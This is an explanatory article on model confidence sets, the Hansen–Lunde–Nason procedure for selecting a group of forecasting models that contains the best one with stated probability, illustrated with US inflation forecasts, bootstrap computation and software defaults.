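# Model confidence sets: choosing a group of forecasting models that contains the best one with a stated probability

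## What does picking a single best forecasting model leave out?

Forecasters usually score each model and keep the one with the best score, which produces a winner even when there is little evidence that it is better than the others. A model confidence set is instead a group of models, selected from a longer list by a statistical procedure, that contains the best model on the list with a probability the user chooses beforehand, often 90 or 95 per cent. The group may have only one or two models if their forecasting records differ clearly, and many if they don't. *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) introduced the standard procedure and applied it to forecasts of US inflation and to equations for the US central bank's interest rate.

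### Scoring a set of inflation forecasts

*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) compares nine models of US consumer price inflation as part of a study of how well such models quantify the uncertainty in their forecasts. These nine are the candidate models, a fixed list, and the comparison has no bearing on models outside it. Some candidates are very simple, such as one that repeats the latest inflation rate. An ARIMA model predicts the next change in inflation from the last change. A dynamic factor model condenses some twenty economic series into a few common movements, and a distributional random forest averages over many decision trees.

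The data run from January 1960 to April 2025. Grob and colleagues fitted every model to the first 40 per cent of the sample, which ends in February 1986. They then moved forward one month at a time, refitting each model on all the data up to that month and making new forecasts, which gave about 470 monthly forecasts per model. Forecasters call this out-of-sample evaluation because each forecast is scored on an outcome that was not used to fit the model.

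Separating the data used for fitting from the data used for testing matters because a flexible model can always fit old data well. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, generated artificial series in which each value depended on the previous three, and fitted models that used from one to fifteen past values. The error on the fitting data fell with every past value added, but the error on new data was lowest with three.

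A loss is a number that scores one forecast against the outcome, lower being better. With squared error as the loss, a forecast of 3.0 per cent in a month when inflation came in at 3.4 has a loss of 0.16. The square root of the average loss is the root mean squared error, which is in percentage points again. For five of the nine models, Grob and colleagues report these values:

| Model | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
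|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest rate repeated | 0.398 | 0.865 | 1.265 | 1.864 |
| ARIMA | 0.362 | 0.849 | 1.254 | 1.873 |
| Dynamic factor model | 0.364 | 0.856 | 1.266 | 1.911 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.483 | 0.920 | 1.307 | 1.921 |
| Distributional random forest | 0.590 | 0.924 | 1.173 | 1.341 |

The table highlights the lowest number in each column the same way, whatever the margin. One month ahead, the ARIMA model beats the factor model by 0.002 of a percentage point. Twelve months ahead, the random forest wins by more than half a point. The winner also depends on the loss function. Three months ahead, the ARIMA model has the lowest squared error, but repeating the latest rate has the lowest absolute error, 0.575 against 0.577.

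A forecaster can compare two models by their loss difference, which is one model's loss minus the other's in the same period. The subtraction removes the loss common to both models. For example, a jump in oil prices that neither model predicted raises both losses but may leave the difference almost unchanged. At one month ahead, the ARIMA and factor models have average squared errors of 0.1310 and 0.1325, so the average loss difference is about 0.0015.

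A model's average loss in the sample covers one stretch of history. Forecasters care about expected loss, the average that the model would approach over an unlimited run of similar periods. The best models are the candidates with the lowest expected loss, and there may be ties. Expected loss can't be observed, so forecasters estimate it with the sample average, whose error shrinks as the record grows.

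The phrase "periods like these" implies that the loss differences are stationary. Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing* defines a stationary series as one whose statistical properties, such as its mean and variance, stay constant over time. If the mean of the loss difference drifts, there is no single expected difference to estimate from the record. Hansen and colleagues impose the condition on the loss differences and not on the losses, so it can still hold through a turbulent decade that raises every model's error equally. They also point out that the condition is implausible when forecasters keep refitting their models on a growing sample, because the models become more precise over time. Grob and colleagues refit this way, as many forecasters do, while Hansen and colleagues fitted their models to a moving window of fixed length.

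### Criteria that return one name

Many analysts choose a model without holding any data back, by means of a formula. The two best known are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which *What is in the model?* (2025), a comparison of methods for choosing variables, gives in their usual form:

AIC = −2 log L + 2k

BIC = −2 log L + k log n

Here L is the likelihood (not a loss), the probability or probability density that the fitted model assigns to the observed data. The model has k parameters, and n is the number of observations. A lower value is better. Extra parameters improve the fit and so lower the first term, and the second term is a penalty for them. Ding and colleagues describe the AIC as approximating out-of-sample loss by adding a correction to the loss on the fitting data. The BIC replaces the 2 in the penalty with log n, which exceeds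 2 from eight observations on. At 470 observations, log n is about 6.15, so the BIC tends to choose smaller models than the AIC does.

Cross-validation does not need a likelihood. The analyst randomly splits the data into a part for fitting and a part for scoring, and repeats this with several different splits. The analyst then picks the model with the lowest average loss on the scoring parts and refits it to all the data. Random splitting assumes that the order of the observations does not matter. Order does matter in a monthly inflation series, so Grob and colleagues moved forward through time instead of splitting at random.

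Suppose two models are fitted to the same 470 observations. The small one has two parameters and a log-likelihood of −200, and the larger one has four parameters and a log-likelihood of −197.5. The AIC values are 404 for the small model and 403 for the larger, so the AIC selects the larger. The BIC values are 412.3 and 419.6, so the BIC selects the small one. Neither criterion gives the probability that another sample of the same length would lead to the same choice. Hansen and colleagues criticize standard practice with the AIC and BIC because it gives the analyst a model but no measure of how uncertain its selection was.

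### How often the better model wins

With two models the uncertainty is easy to calculate. Suppose model A is truly better than model B. In each period, subtract A's loss from B's. This loss difference has a positive mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Over n independent periods its average also has mean μ, but its standard deviation, known as the standard error, is only σ/√n. The average is approximately normal when n is large. Model A gets the better score whenever the average is above zero, and the probability of that is

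P(A wins) = Φ(√n × μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the true gap is 0.1 standard deviations of the loss difference, 100 periods give Φ(1), or about 0.84, and 400 periods give Φ(2), or about 0.98. Other gaps give these probabilities:

| True gap (μ/σ) | 25 periods | 100 periods | 400 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
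| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |

Halving the gap has the same effect as cutting the record to a quarter of its length. In monthly data, 100 periods are a little over eight years and 400 are thirty-three. Real records often contain less information than their length suggests, because the periods are not independent. When twelve-month-ahead forecasts are made in consecutive months, the same surprises affect both forecasts for eleven of the twelve months. A run of 470 months contains only 39 separate twelve-month spans, and with 39 independent periods and a gap of 0.1, the better model ranks first with probability 0.73.

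By a common rule of thumb, an average is distinguishable from zero if it is at least two standard errors away. The ARIMA model's average lead over the factor model is 0.0015 over 470 months, so it meets this rule only if the monthly loss difference has a standard deviation below about 0.016, roughly an eighth of either model's average squared error. The two models' errors would have to be very nearly the same month after month. Otherwise the record is not enough to determine which model has the lower expected loss.

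The rule of thumb is a rough version of a hypothesis test. The analyst starts from the hypothesis that two models have equal expected loss, and rejects it if the average loss difference is further from zero than chance would readily produce. The significance level, usually 5 per cent, is the probability of rejecting the hypothesis when it is true. At that level, the analyst rejects when the average difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. This is a stricter standard than having the lower average loss. If the true gap is 0.1 standard deviations, the better model has the lower average loss in 84 per cent of 100-period records and 98 per cent of 400-period records, but the test detects the difference in only 17 and 52 per cent of them.

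Knowing which model scored best is less informative when there are more candidates. Suppose ten models have equal expected loss, and their losses are equally variable and equally correlated with one another. By symmetry, each has a one in ten chance of the best score. A report of the results would still show one model with the lowest score, just as it would if that model were really better.

The lowest average loss tends to make the winning model look better than it is. If ten models are equally good and their average losses vary independently with the same standard deviation, the lowest is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the true expected loss. Running the two-model test on the best and worst scorers does not help. The test would find a "significant" difference between them at the 5 per cent level in about 63 per cent of records, because the 5 per cent figure assumes that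 the pair was chosen before anyone looked at the scores.

### When the omission matters

For someone who only needs a forecast, the omission may matter little. Ding and colleagues note that a selected model may be just the "lucky winner among a few close competitors" and still predict about as well as any candidate could. The two-model example supports this, because the worse model is often chosen only when it is barely worse. At 100 periods, the probability of choosing the worse model times the extra loss per period from using it is never more than about 0.017 standard deviations of the loss difference, whatever the true gap between the models.

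The same authors warn that using the selected model for insight or interpretation can be severely misleading, and inflation research shows how much conclusions can depend on how models rank. In *Forecasting Inflation*, Stock and Watson (1999) studied twelve-month forecasts, starting from the Phillips curve, the relation between unemployment and inflation, and found that it forecast reasonably well. Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian concluded in 2001 that no version of it beat the assumption that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year.

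Hansen and colleagues later recomputed nineteen such forecasts of consumer price inflation for two periods. From 1970 to 1983, a forecast based on housing permits had the lowest root mean squared error, 2.114, but it ranked sixteenth from 1984 to 1996. The best forecast in the later period repeated the past year's inflation and had an error of 1.207. It had ranked fifteenth in the earlier period.

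Chance may account for part of this reversal, but expected losses may also have changed, because inflation behaved differently after 1983, when the volatility of the 1970s had passed. Stock and Watson's later survey, *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, describes the performance of Phillips curve forecasts as "episodic", sometimes better and sometimes worse than a good benchmark that uses only past inflation. A ranking from a single period does not reveal either problem. A measure of uncertainty addresses chance, but it does not protect against expected losses that change after the record ends.

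Statisticians usually report an estimate with a confidence interval, whose width shows how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose the average loss difference between two models is exactly 0.1 standard deviations. With 100 independent periods, the 95 per cent interval for the true difference runs from about −0.10 to 0.30. It includes zero, so the models may be equally good, or the apparent loser may even be slightly better. With 400 periods, the same average gives an interval from just above 0 to 0.20, so the apparent winner is probably the better model.

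Comparing ten models in pairs produces 45 confidence intervals, which together do not give a usable answer to which model is best. Hansen and colleagues applied the idea of a confidence interval to the choice of model. Their procedure returns a subset of the candidates, and the size of the subset indicates uncertainty as the width of an interval does. If all ten models are equally good, the procedure is designed to return all ten with the chosen probability, whereas a single-model criterion would return only one.

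## What does a model confidence set guarantee, and how does elimination deliver it?

The best models on the candidate list are a fixed but unknown group, which Hansen and colleagues define through expected loss differences. For candidates i and j, let μᵢⱼ be the expected value of i's loss minus j's loss in the same period, so that i is the better model when μᵢⱼ is negative. The best models are

M* = {i in M0 : μᵢⱼ ≤ 0 for every j in M0}

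where M0 is the full list of candidates. Suppose models A to E have expected squared errors of 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6. Then M* contains A and B, which tie. C is not in M*, although it is only slightly worse.

If the forecaster had never considered A and B, C would be the only best model. The definition does not require any candidate to describe correctly how the data arise, so M* may consist of the least bad of several poor models. The candidates can also be things other than models, such as the medical treatments and trading rules that Hansen and colleagues mention.

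### The guarantee

The user chooses α, for example 0.05 for a 95 per cent set. The main part of the guarantee is that, as the number of periods n grows, the probability

P(M* is contained in the MCS)

is at least 1 − α in the limit. The set must contain all the best models, not just one of them. The probability describes the procedure, not a particular result. M* stays the same, while the returned set would vary from one record to another. Once an analyst has computed a set from a given record, it either contains M* or it does not.

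The second part of the guarantee is that each inferior model's probability of remaining in the set tends to zero. Without it, a procedure could meet the first condition by always returning the whole list. Hansen and colleagues prove both parts in their Theorem 1. Their Corollary 1 adds that if there is only one best model, the probability that the set contains only that model tends to one, rather than just to 1 − α.

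With two models, the procedure reduces to a single two-model test, and the normal approximation used earlier shows how it behaves. Suppose the true gap is 0.1 standard deviations of the loss difference, the periods are independent, and α is 0.05:

| Periods | Both models kept | Only the better kept | Only the worse kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.002 |
| 400 | 0.48 | 0.52 | below 0.001 |
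| 1,300 | 0.05 | 0.95 | below 0.001 |

The better model is almost always in the set, even with a short record. Removing the worse one takes a much longer record of 1,300 monthly observations, or 108 years. If the two models were equally good, the set would exclude one of them in 5 per cent of records, however long the records are.

### The elimination procedure

The procedure starts with all the candidates and removes them one at a time:

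1. Let the working set be the full list, M0.
2. Test, at level α, the hypothesis that all models in the working set have the same expected loss. This is the equivalence test.
3. If the test does not reject the hypothesis, stop. The working set is the model confidence set.
4. If the test rejects, apply the elimination rule, which names one model to drop. Remove that model and return to step 2.

If only one model remains, the procedure stops because there is nothing to compare it with. Statisticians often say that a test "accepts" a hypothesis when it does not reject it. Here, acceptance means only that the record does not provide enough evidence against the hypothesis that the remaining models are equally good, so they may still differ.

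*Testing Firm Conduct* (2023), an economics paper that compares models of firms' behaviour, includes an example with three models. For each pair, the analyst divides the difference in fit by its standard error. The ratio for models 1 and 2 is the largest in absolute value. If it exceeds the critical value for the largest of three ratios, the procedure drops model 1. The ratio for the remaining models, 2 and 3, is 0.32, below the 1.96 that a 5 per cent test of two models requires, so the procedure stops and returns both.

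### Three conditions and a proof

Hansen and colleagues do not tie the theorem to a particular test. They assume three properties, which must hold for every subset of the candidates as the record grows:

- **Level:** if all models in the subset are equally good, the test rejects with probability at most α.
- **Power:** if they are not all equally good, the probability that the test rejects tends to one.
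- **Ordering:** if they are not all equally good, the probability that the elimination rule names one of the best models tends to zero.

The level and power conditions are standard requirements for a hypothesis test. The ordering condition requires the elimination rule to remove the inferior models before any of the best.

The proof of the theorem must account for two possible failures before the working set shrinks to M*: the test might accept too early, or the elimination rule might pick a best model for removal. For any particular subset with unequal models, the power and ordering conditions make the probability of either failure tend to zero as the record grows. A finite list of models has finitely many subsets (five models have 31 nonempty ones), so the probability of a failure at even one of them also tends to zero. With a long enough record, the procedure therefore almost certainly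 removes the inferior models and reaches exactly M*.

At that point the hypothesis of equal expected loss is true for the first time, and by the level condition the test rejects it with probability at most α. If the test accepts, the procedure returns M*. If it rejects, the procedure drops at least one best model. Coverage in the limit is therefore at least 1 − α, and the inferior models have been eliminated in either case. If M* has only one member, there is no test left to run once only that model is left, which proves the corollary.

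The published proof differs from this argument because it applies the three conditions to whatever working set the procedure has reached. Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, object that Hansen and colleagues assumed the conditions only for subsets fixed in advance, whereas the data determine the working set. They call this a fundamental gap, which the statistician Johanna Ziegel had pointed out to them, and conclude that the proofs need stronger assumptions that hold uniformly. For Theorem 1, a finite list of candidates is enough to close the gap, because the probabilities of failure at all the fixed subsets can be added up and M* is itself a fixed set. The list must stay the same as the record grows, so this repair does not cover a comparison in which the number of candidates increases with the number of periods.

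### Why repeated tests do not accumulate error

The chance of at least one false rejection, called the familywise error rate, usually rises with the number of tests. Nine independent tests of true hypotheses, each at the 5 per cent level, produce at least one false rejection 37 per cent of the time. Reducing ten candidates to one also takes nine tests.

The elimination procedure avoids this problem because it runs each test only if the previous one rejected. If all ten candidates are equally good, the procedure can lose a best model only when the first test rejects, which happens in at most 5 per cent of long records. Any further tests and removals happen only in those same records, so they don't increase the probability of losing at least one best model.

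Now suppose that only A and B are best among A to E. The tests that remove C, D and E reject false hypotheses, so these rejections are not errors. An error is possible only once A and B are the two models left, so the familywise error rate is the error rate of the one test that compares them. This holds in long records, where the ordering condition ensures that the inferior models are removed first.

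Other stepwise procedures control error in a similar way. Goeman and Solari (2010), in *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control*, proved that two conditions are sufficient for a procedure to control the familywise error rate. First, it must control the rate in the critical case, where it has already rejected every false hypothesis and no true one. Second, it must be monotone, meaning that if it would reject a hypothesis after one set of rejections, it must also reject it after any larger set that includes the first. If the procedure would make no false rejection in the critical case, monotonicity implies that it makes none earlier. Monotonicity must hold even between sets of rejections that could never occur in the same run. Goeman and Solari give a counterexample in which the critical values never rise during any run, but the error rate is still too high.

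For a model confidence set, the critical case is a working set equal to M*. Goeman and Solari's theorem does not apply to the elimination procedure because the procedure is not monotone. It never drops a model that is the only one left, but it might have dropped the same model earlier, when competitors that had done well by luck were still in the working set. The ordering condition protects the best models at the earlier stages, but it holds only in the limit.

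### Matching the test to the elimination rule

In short records, the elimination rule may pick a best model for removal while inferior models are still in the working set. When the data contain little information, the test usually accepts early and the set stays large, which Hansen and colleagues consider acceptable because it correctly reflects the uncertainty. The more serious problem occurs when the test correctly rejects equal performance but the rule then removes a best model.

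This can happen because a test may show that the models in a group are not equally good without showing which model is worse. Hansen and colleagues compare this to a murder inquiry, where it is easier to establish that a killing took place than to identify the killer. Similarly, a joint test in a regression may reject the hypothesis that all the coefficients are zero even though no single coefficient is distinguishable from zero.

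They therefore require the test and the rule to be coherent. Imagine subtracting from every loss difference its true mean, so that all the models become equally good while the random variation stays the same. Let P₀ denote probabilities in this artificial setting. A test and a rule are coherent if

P(the test rejects and the rule names a best model) ≤ P₀(the test rejects).

The right-hand side is the test's false alarm rate, which its designer keeps near α. So under coherency, the chance of removing a best model from a given subset is at most about α, even if the subset contains inferior models.

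One way to make the test and the elimination rule coherent is to base both on the same scores. The analyst scores each model by how much worse it has performed than the others, relative to the uncertainty of that comparison. The test rejects if the largest score is too high, and the rule drops the model with that score. A best model has an expected excess loss of zero or less, so it is no more likely to get a high score than if all the models were equal. A test that combines all the differences into one total does not have this property, because a high total may come from many small differences. Requiring coherency can therefore rule out the most powerful test available.

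Theorem 2 is intended to extend the coverage guarantee to records of any length. If the probability that the test rejects equal loss and the elimination rule names a best model is at most α, whether or not the hypothesis of equal loss is true, then the set contains M* with probability at least 1 − α. The proof considers only the first time the rule names a best model, because later eliminations of best models can occur only in records where the procedure has already failed.

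The objection from Kim and Ramdas is more damaging here, because there is no long record to make the early failures negligible. Suppose A is the only best model, B and C are inferior, and α is 0.05. The procedure drops A at the first step in 5 per cent of records, drops C and then A in another 5 per cent, and drops B and then A in a further 5 per cent. If no other records lead to the removal of A from any subset, the chance of wrongly dropping A is exactly 5 per cent for each of the three subsets, as the theorem requires, but the procedure loses A in 15 per cent of records.

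The three groups of records would normally overlap, because a record in which A looks much worse than B counts against A in both subsets that contain B. The true error rate would then be closer to 5 per cent, but the theorem's condition does not ensure this overlap. The theorem holds if the 5 per cent limit applies to the whole run, but assuming that is almost the same as assuming the conclusion. Kim and Ramdas suggest that corrections for multiple testing may be needed.

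### A p-value for each model

The set of models that survives one run depends on the chosen α. Hansen and colleagues also calculate an MCS p-value for each model, which shows whether the model would survive at any given α. The analyst runs the elimination to the end, ignoring the stopping rule, and records the p-value of each equivalence test. A p-value is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of evidence against it at least as strong as that observed, and the test rejects when the p-value is below α. A model's MCS p-value is the highest p-value among all the tests up to and including the one after which the rule would drop it.

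In their illustration, the tests have these p-values:

| Order of elimination | p-value of the test | MCS p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2nd | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3rd | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 4th | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 5th | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 6th | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 7th | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 8th | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| … | … | … |
| Last | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The third model in the elimination order has an MCS p-value of 0.04, although the test that precedes its removal has a p-value of 0.02. At α = 0.03, the first test rejects and the procedure drops the first model. The second test has a p-value of 0.04, so it does not reject, and the procedure stops with the third model still in the set. An MCS p-value of 0.02 would wrongly imply that the procedure had removed it. The procedure removes the third model only when α is above 0.04, because the first three tests all reject only above that level.

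The same reasoning proves Theorem 3, which states that a model is in the set at level α exactly when its MCS p-value is at least α. The MCS p-value is the highest p-value from the tests up to the model's turn for removal. If it is below α, all of these tests reject and the procedure removes the model. Otherwise at least one of them accepts, and the procedure stops before removing the model. The 95 per cent set therefore always contains the 90 per cent set. In the illustration, the procedure removes four models at α = 0.05 and six at α = 0.10.

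The last surviving model gets an MCS p-value of 1 by convention, since it is as good as itself. An MCS p-value is not the probability that a model is the best. Probabilities of being the single best model would add up to 1, but the MCS p-values of the nineteen inflation forecasts for 1970 to 1983 that Hansen and colleagues compared add up to about 5.5. Among these, the forecast based on housing permits has a value of 1.00, and the one that repeats the past month's rate has 0.001.

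MCS p-values do not always follow the ranking by average loss either. In the same period, a forecast based on growth in payroll employment had a larger root mean squared error than one based on growth in industrial production (2.408 against 2.344), but also a higher MCS p-value (0.430 against 0.306). The elimination rule considers both the size of a model's shortfall and how precisely the record measures it, so it can eliminate a model with a small but consistent shortfall before one with a larger but erratic shortfall.

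### What the loss differences must satisfy

The theorems require a finite list of candidates and an expected loss difference that is the same in every period. The standard implementation estimates the distribution of the test statistic by resampling the record, which requires somewhat stronger assumptions. Hansen and colleagues assume that the loss differences are strictly stationary, so their joint distribution does not change over time. They also assume that the dependence between periods fades quickly enough as the periods move apart, and that extreme values are not too frequent. Under these conditions, the average loss difference is approximately normal in a long record. Overlapping twelve-month-ahead forecasts are compatible with fading dependence because the link between their errors disappears after eleven months.

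Turbulence that raises every model's loss is harmless only if it raises each loss by the same amount. Suppose two models have expected losses of 1.0 and 1.2. If a more turbulent period adds 0.5 to both, the difference is still 0.2. If it doubles both, to 2.0 and 2.4, the difference rises to 0.4, so the loss differences are no longer stationary.

Each loss difference must also vary, which rules out two candidates that always produce the same forecast. A related problem arises when one model contains another as a special case and its extra variables have no predictive value. As the data used for fitting accumulate, the larger model's estimates of the extra coefficients approach zero and the two forecasts converge, so the usual normal approximation can fail. Hansen and colleagues advise caution whenever forecasts depend on estimated parameters, though the moving window they used avoids some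 of these problems.

Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential model confidence sets*, question whether stationarity holds in practice, because forecasters learn from past errors and correct their biases. If models improve in this way, M* as Hansen and colleagues define it may not exist. Arnold and colleagues also point out that the 2011 guarantee applies to a single analysis of a record whose length does not depend on the data. It does not cover an analyst who recomputes the set every month and stops once it is small enough.

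## How is the set computed from a record of forecast losses?

The computation uses only a table of losses with n rows, one per period, and m columns, one per candidate model. For the consumer price forecasts of 1970 to 1983 that Hansen and colleagues compared, the table has 168 rows and 19 columns. After filling it in, the analyst no longer needs the forecasts or the models, so the procedure also works when forecasters do not disclose their methods.

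### The test statistics

For models i and j, let d̄ᵢⱼ be the average over the n periods of i's loss minus j's loss. The pairwise statistic divides this average by an estimate of its standard error:

tᵢⱼ = d̄ᵢⱼ / se(d̄ᵢⱼ)

A positive value means that model i did worse than model j. Economists know this ratio from the test for comparing two forecasts that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. The standard error depends on how closely the two models' losses move together. If each loss has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is ρ, the loss difference has a variance of 2(1 − ρ). This variance is 2 for uncorrelated losses but only 0.1 at a correlation of 0.95, so a small gap in average loss is much easier to detect between models that make nearly the same errors.

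The analyst can also compare a model with the whole working set. Let d̄ᵢ. be model i's average loss minus the average loss of all the models in the working set, including i. Then

tᵢ. = d̄ᵢ. / se(d̄ᵢ.)

*The Model Confidence Set package for R* (Bernardi and Catania, 2014) leaves model i out of the group average. This scales up the numerator and the standard error by the same factor, so the ratio does not change.

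Each kind of ratio leads to a test statistic for the hypothesis that all models in the working set are equally good:

T_R = the largest absolute value of tᵢⱼ over all pairs

T_max = the largest tᵢ. over all models

With T_R, the elimination rule drops the worse model of the pair that produced the largest value. With T_max, it drops the model with the largest value of tᵢ·. Hansen and colleagues prove that both combinations of test and rule are coherent.

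A more traditional choice is a quadratic-form test, which combines all the average differences into one weighted total and compares it with a chi-squared distribution. The weights come from the covariance matrix of m − 1 loss differences. With 100 models this matrix has 4,950 distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from a few hundred periods. The total also doesn't identify which model to drop, so to restore coherency the analyst would have to test the smaller groups within any rejected group, except those inside a group that has already passed. This could require many tests, since 19 models form 524,268 groups of two or more. T_R and T_max avoid both problems because they need only a standard error for each ratio, and the largest ratio identifies the model to drop.

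### An example with four models

Suppose four models have average losses of 1.00 (A), 1.03 (B), 1.10 (C) and 1.40 (D). The difference between any two averages has a standard error of 0.05, the averages are approximately normal, and the losses are equally correlated. Under these assumptions, T_R has a known distribution when all models are equally good, with 10 per cent critical values of about 2.29 for four models, 2.05 for three and 1.64 for two.

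| Working set | Widest gap | T_R | 10% critical value | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | D against A, 0.40 | 8.0 | 2.29 | about 0 |
| A, B, C | C against A, 0.10 | 2.0 | 2.05 | 0.11 |
| A, B | B against A, 0.03 | 0.6 | 1.64 | 0.55 |

At α = 0.10, the first test rejects and the procedure drops D. The second test does not reject, because the statistic, 2.0, is below the critical value, 2.05, so the 90 per cent set contains A, B and C. The last row is needed here only for the MCS p-values, which are about 0 for D, 0.11 for C, 0.55 for B and 1 for A. At α = 0.25, the second test also rejects, so the procedure drops C and the 75 per cent set contains A and B.

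A two-model test of C against A at the 10 per cent level would reject equal performance, since 2.0 exceeds 1.64. However, that critical value applies only to a pair chosen in advance. If A, B and C were equally good, the largest of their three ratios would exceed 1.64 in about 23 per cent of records. Raising the critical value to 2.05 reduces this to 10 per cent.

T_max gives a different 90 per cent set from the same losses. It also drops D first. The remaining models, A, B and C, have an average loss of 1.043, and C's loss is 0.057 higher. The standard error of that difference is 0.029, so the ratio is 1.96. This exceeds the 10 per cent critical value for three models, which is about 1.83, and the p-value is about 0.07. The procedure therefore drops C and returns only A and B.

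The two statistics differ because C is behind both A and B. T_max uses both gaps, while T_R uses only the wider one. If B's loss were 1.07 instead of 1.03, B would be close to C, and A would be ahead of both. The p-value for T_R would still be 0.11, but the p-value for T_max would rise to about 0.20. Neither statistic is always better at removing models. If an analyst runs both and reports the smaller set, that set no longer has the stated coverage.

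### The block bootstrap

In real data the correlations differ from pair to pair. Hansen and colleagues show that the distribution of T_max in long records depends on all of them, so no general table of critical values exists. Their solution is the bootstrap, which draws many artificial records from the actual one and measures how much the statistic varies between them. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2010), in their *Appendix*, give the steps for T_max, and those for T_R are nearly the same:

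1. Choose a block length l and a number of resamples B. For each resample, pick a starting period at random and take l consecutive periods from there, continuing from the first period if the record runs out. Repeat until the resample has n periods.
2. Calculate each model's average loss over the resampled periods, using the same periods for every model.
3. Recentre by subtracting the model's average loss in the actual record.
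4. For the models in the working set, estimate the standard errors from how much the recentred differences vary across the B resamples.
5. In each resample, divide the recentred differences by these standard errors and record the largest ratio.
6. The p-value is the share of resamples in which this largest ratio exceeds the statistic from the actual record. If it is below α, drop the model that the elimination rule names and return to step 4 with the same resamples.

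The p-value formula in step 6 of the *Appendix* has its inequality reversed. Anyone who programmed it as printed would get roughly one minus the p-value and keep models the procedure should drop.

With twelve periods and blocks of three, starting points of 5, 11, 4 and 9 produce the resample 5, 6, 7, 11, 12, 1, 4, 5, 6, 9, 10, 11. Periods 5, 6 and 11 appear twice, and periods 2, 3 and 8 are missing. Using the same periods for all models preserves the correlation between their losses. Taking whole blocks preserves most of the dependence between neighbouring periods.

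Recentring subtracts each model's original average loss from its resampled average, so that the resamples behave as if all models were equally good. Without it, D would trail A by about 0.40 in the typical resample, and the observed gap of 0.40 would look ordinary. Suppose one resample of the four-model record gives average losses of 1.02, 1.01, 1.13 and 1.39. Subtracting the original averages leaves 0.02, −0.02, 0.03 and −0.01. The widest gap is 0.05, between C and B, which makes the ratio 1.0. This is below the observed 8.0 in the first round and 2.0 in the second, so this resample does not add to either p-value. About 112 of 1,000 resamples should exceed 2.0 in the second round, which gives the p-value of 0.11 in the table.

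### Choosing the block length, the resamples and α

Blocks that are too short make the standard errors too small, so the procedure removes too many models. For example, if the correlation between the loss differences of twelve-month-ahead forecasts falls steadily from 1 in the same month to 0 twelve months apart, the correct standard error of the average is about 3.5 times the one obtained by resampling single months. Blocks of twelve months give about 82 per cent of the correct standard error and blocks of 24 months about 91 per cent, because every join between blocks breaks some of the dependence. But longer blocks also make the estimate erratic, because a 168-month record contains only seven separate blocks of 24 months.

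The best block length depends on how persistent the loss differences are, which is hard to estimate when there are many models. Hansen and colleagues therefore advise trying several lengths and checking that the result is not sensitive to the choice. They report MCS p-values for their inflation forecasts with blocks of 6, 9 and 12 months. For consumer prices from 1970 to 1983, the 75 per cent set contains the same seven models at all three lengths, while the 90 per cent set has eight models with 6-month blocks and nine with 9- or 12-month blocks.

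Some individual models are much more sensitive to block length. One forecast uses a single factor extracted from many interest rates. For 1984 to 1996, with a price index for household consumption in place of the consumer price index, its MCS p-value is 0.029 with blocks of 6 months, 0.085 with 9 and 0.161 with 12. It is therefore in the 90 per cent set only with 12-month blocks.

The number of resamples affects only the precision of the p-value. With 1,000 resamples, a p-value of about 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.01 from the random draws alone, and with 100 resamples the standard error is 0.03. In the four-model example, where C's p-value is 0.11, an analyst using 100 resamples would get a value below 0.10 and drop C in about three runs out of ten, compared with about one in ten using 1,000 resamples. More resamples can't make up for a short record, since every resample draws from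 the same n periods.

The level α sets the balance between coverage and the number of models kept. Hansen and colleagues report 90 and 75 per cent sets for inflation. A 75 per cent set removes more models but may exclude one of the best in up to a quarter of long records. Publishing the MCS p-values lets readers apply their own level, but anyone who chooses α after seeing which models it removes can't claim the corresponding coverage.

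### Software and running time

The most direct implementation for the statistical language R is the package MCS. Its current manual, Catania (2026), in *Model Confidence Set Procedure*, describes version 0.2.1, released in October 2026. For Python there is arch, a package for financial econometrics and bootstrap methods. The R package rugarch, whose help page is *Model Confidence Set Test*, is mainly for volatility models but includes the procedure. The default settings are quite different:

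| Software | α | Resamples | Statistic | Block length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCS (R) | 0.15 | 1,000 | T_max | automatic, at least 3 |
| arch (Python) | set by the user | 1,000 | T_R | square root of n |
| rugarch (R) | set by the user | 100 | T_R and a semi-quadratic statistic | 1 |

The MCS package fits an autoregressive model, which predicts a series from its own past, to every pairwise loss difference. It uses the largest number of significant coefficients as the block length. On a record of 470 months, arch would use blocks of 21 months by default, and its resampling scheme, the stationary bootstrap, varies the block length at random around this value. Its documentation advises users to choose a length that suits their data, and a separate function in arch estimates one from the autocorrelations of a series. rugarch uses a default block length of 1, so it resamples single periods and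 ignores dependence over time. *mcsTest*, the equivalent command in Aptech's GAUSS language, uses an α of 0.15 and 5,000 resamples by default.

These differences can change the result. In the four-model example, an analyst using the MCS defaults would get A and B, but one using arch at the 5 per cent level would also keep C. The packages also treat exact ties differently. MCS keeps a model whose p-value equals α, as Hansen and colleagues' definition requires, but arch excludes it. Such ties occur because with 1,000 resamples every p-value is a multiple of 0.001. A published set is therefore hard to reproduce unless the author states the statistic, the block length, the number of resamples and α.

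The time and memory needed to compute the set depend mostly on the number of models, m. With T_R, the number of pairs grows with the square of m, and the procedure may need to search them again after each of up to m − 1 eliminations. Doubling the number of models therefore takes about four times the memory and eight times the time. The T_R method in arch stores every pairwise difference for every resample, which with 1,000 resamples takes about 80 megabytes for 100 models and 8 gigabytes for 1,000. T_max needs only one average per model and resample, but the group average and the ratios must be recalculated after each elimination.

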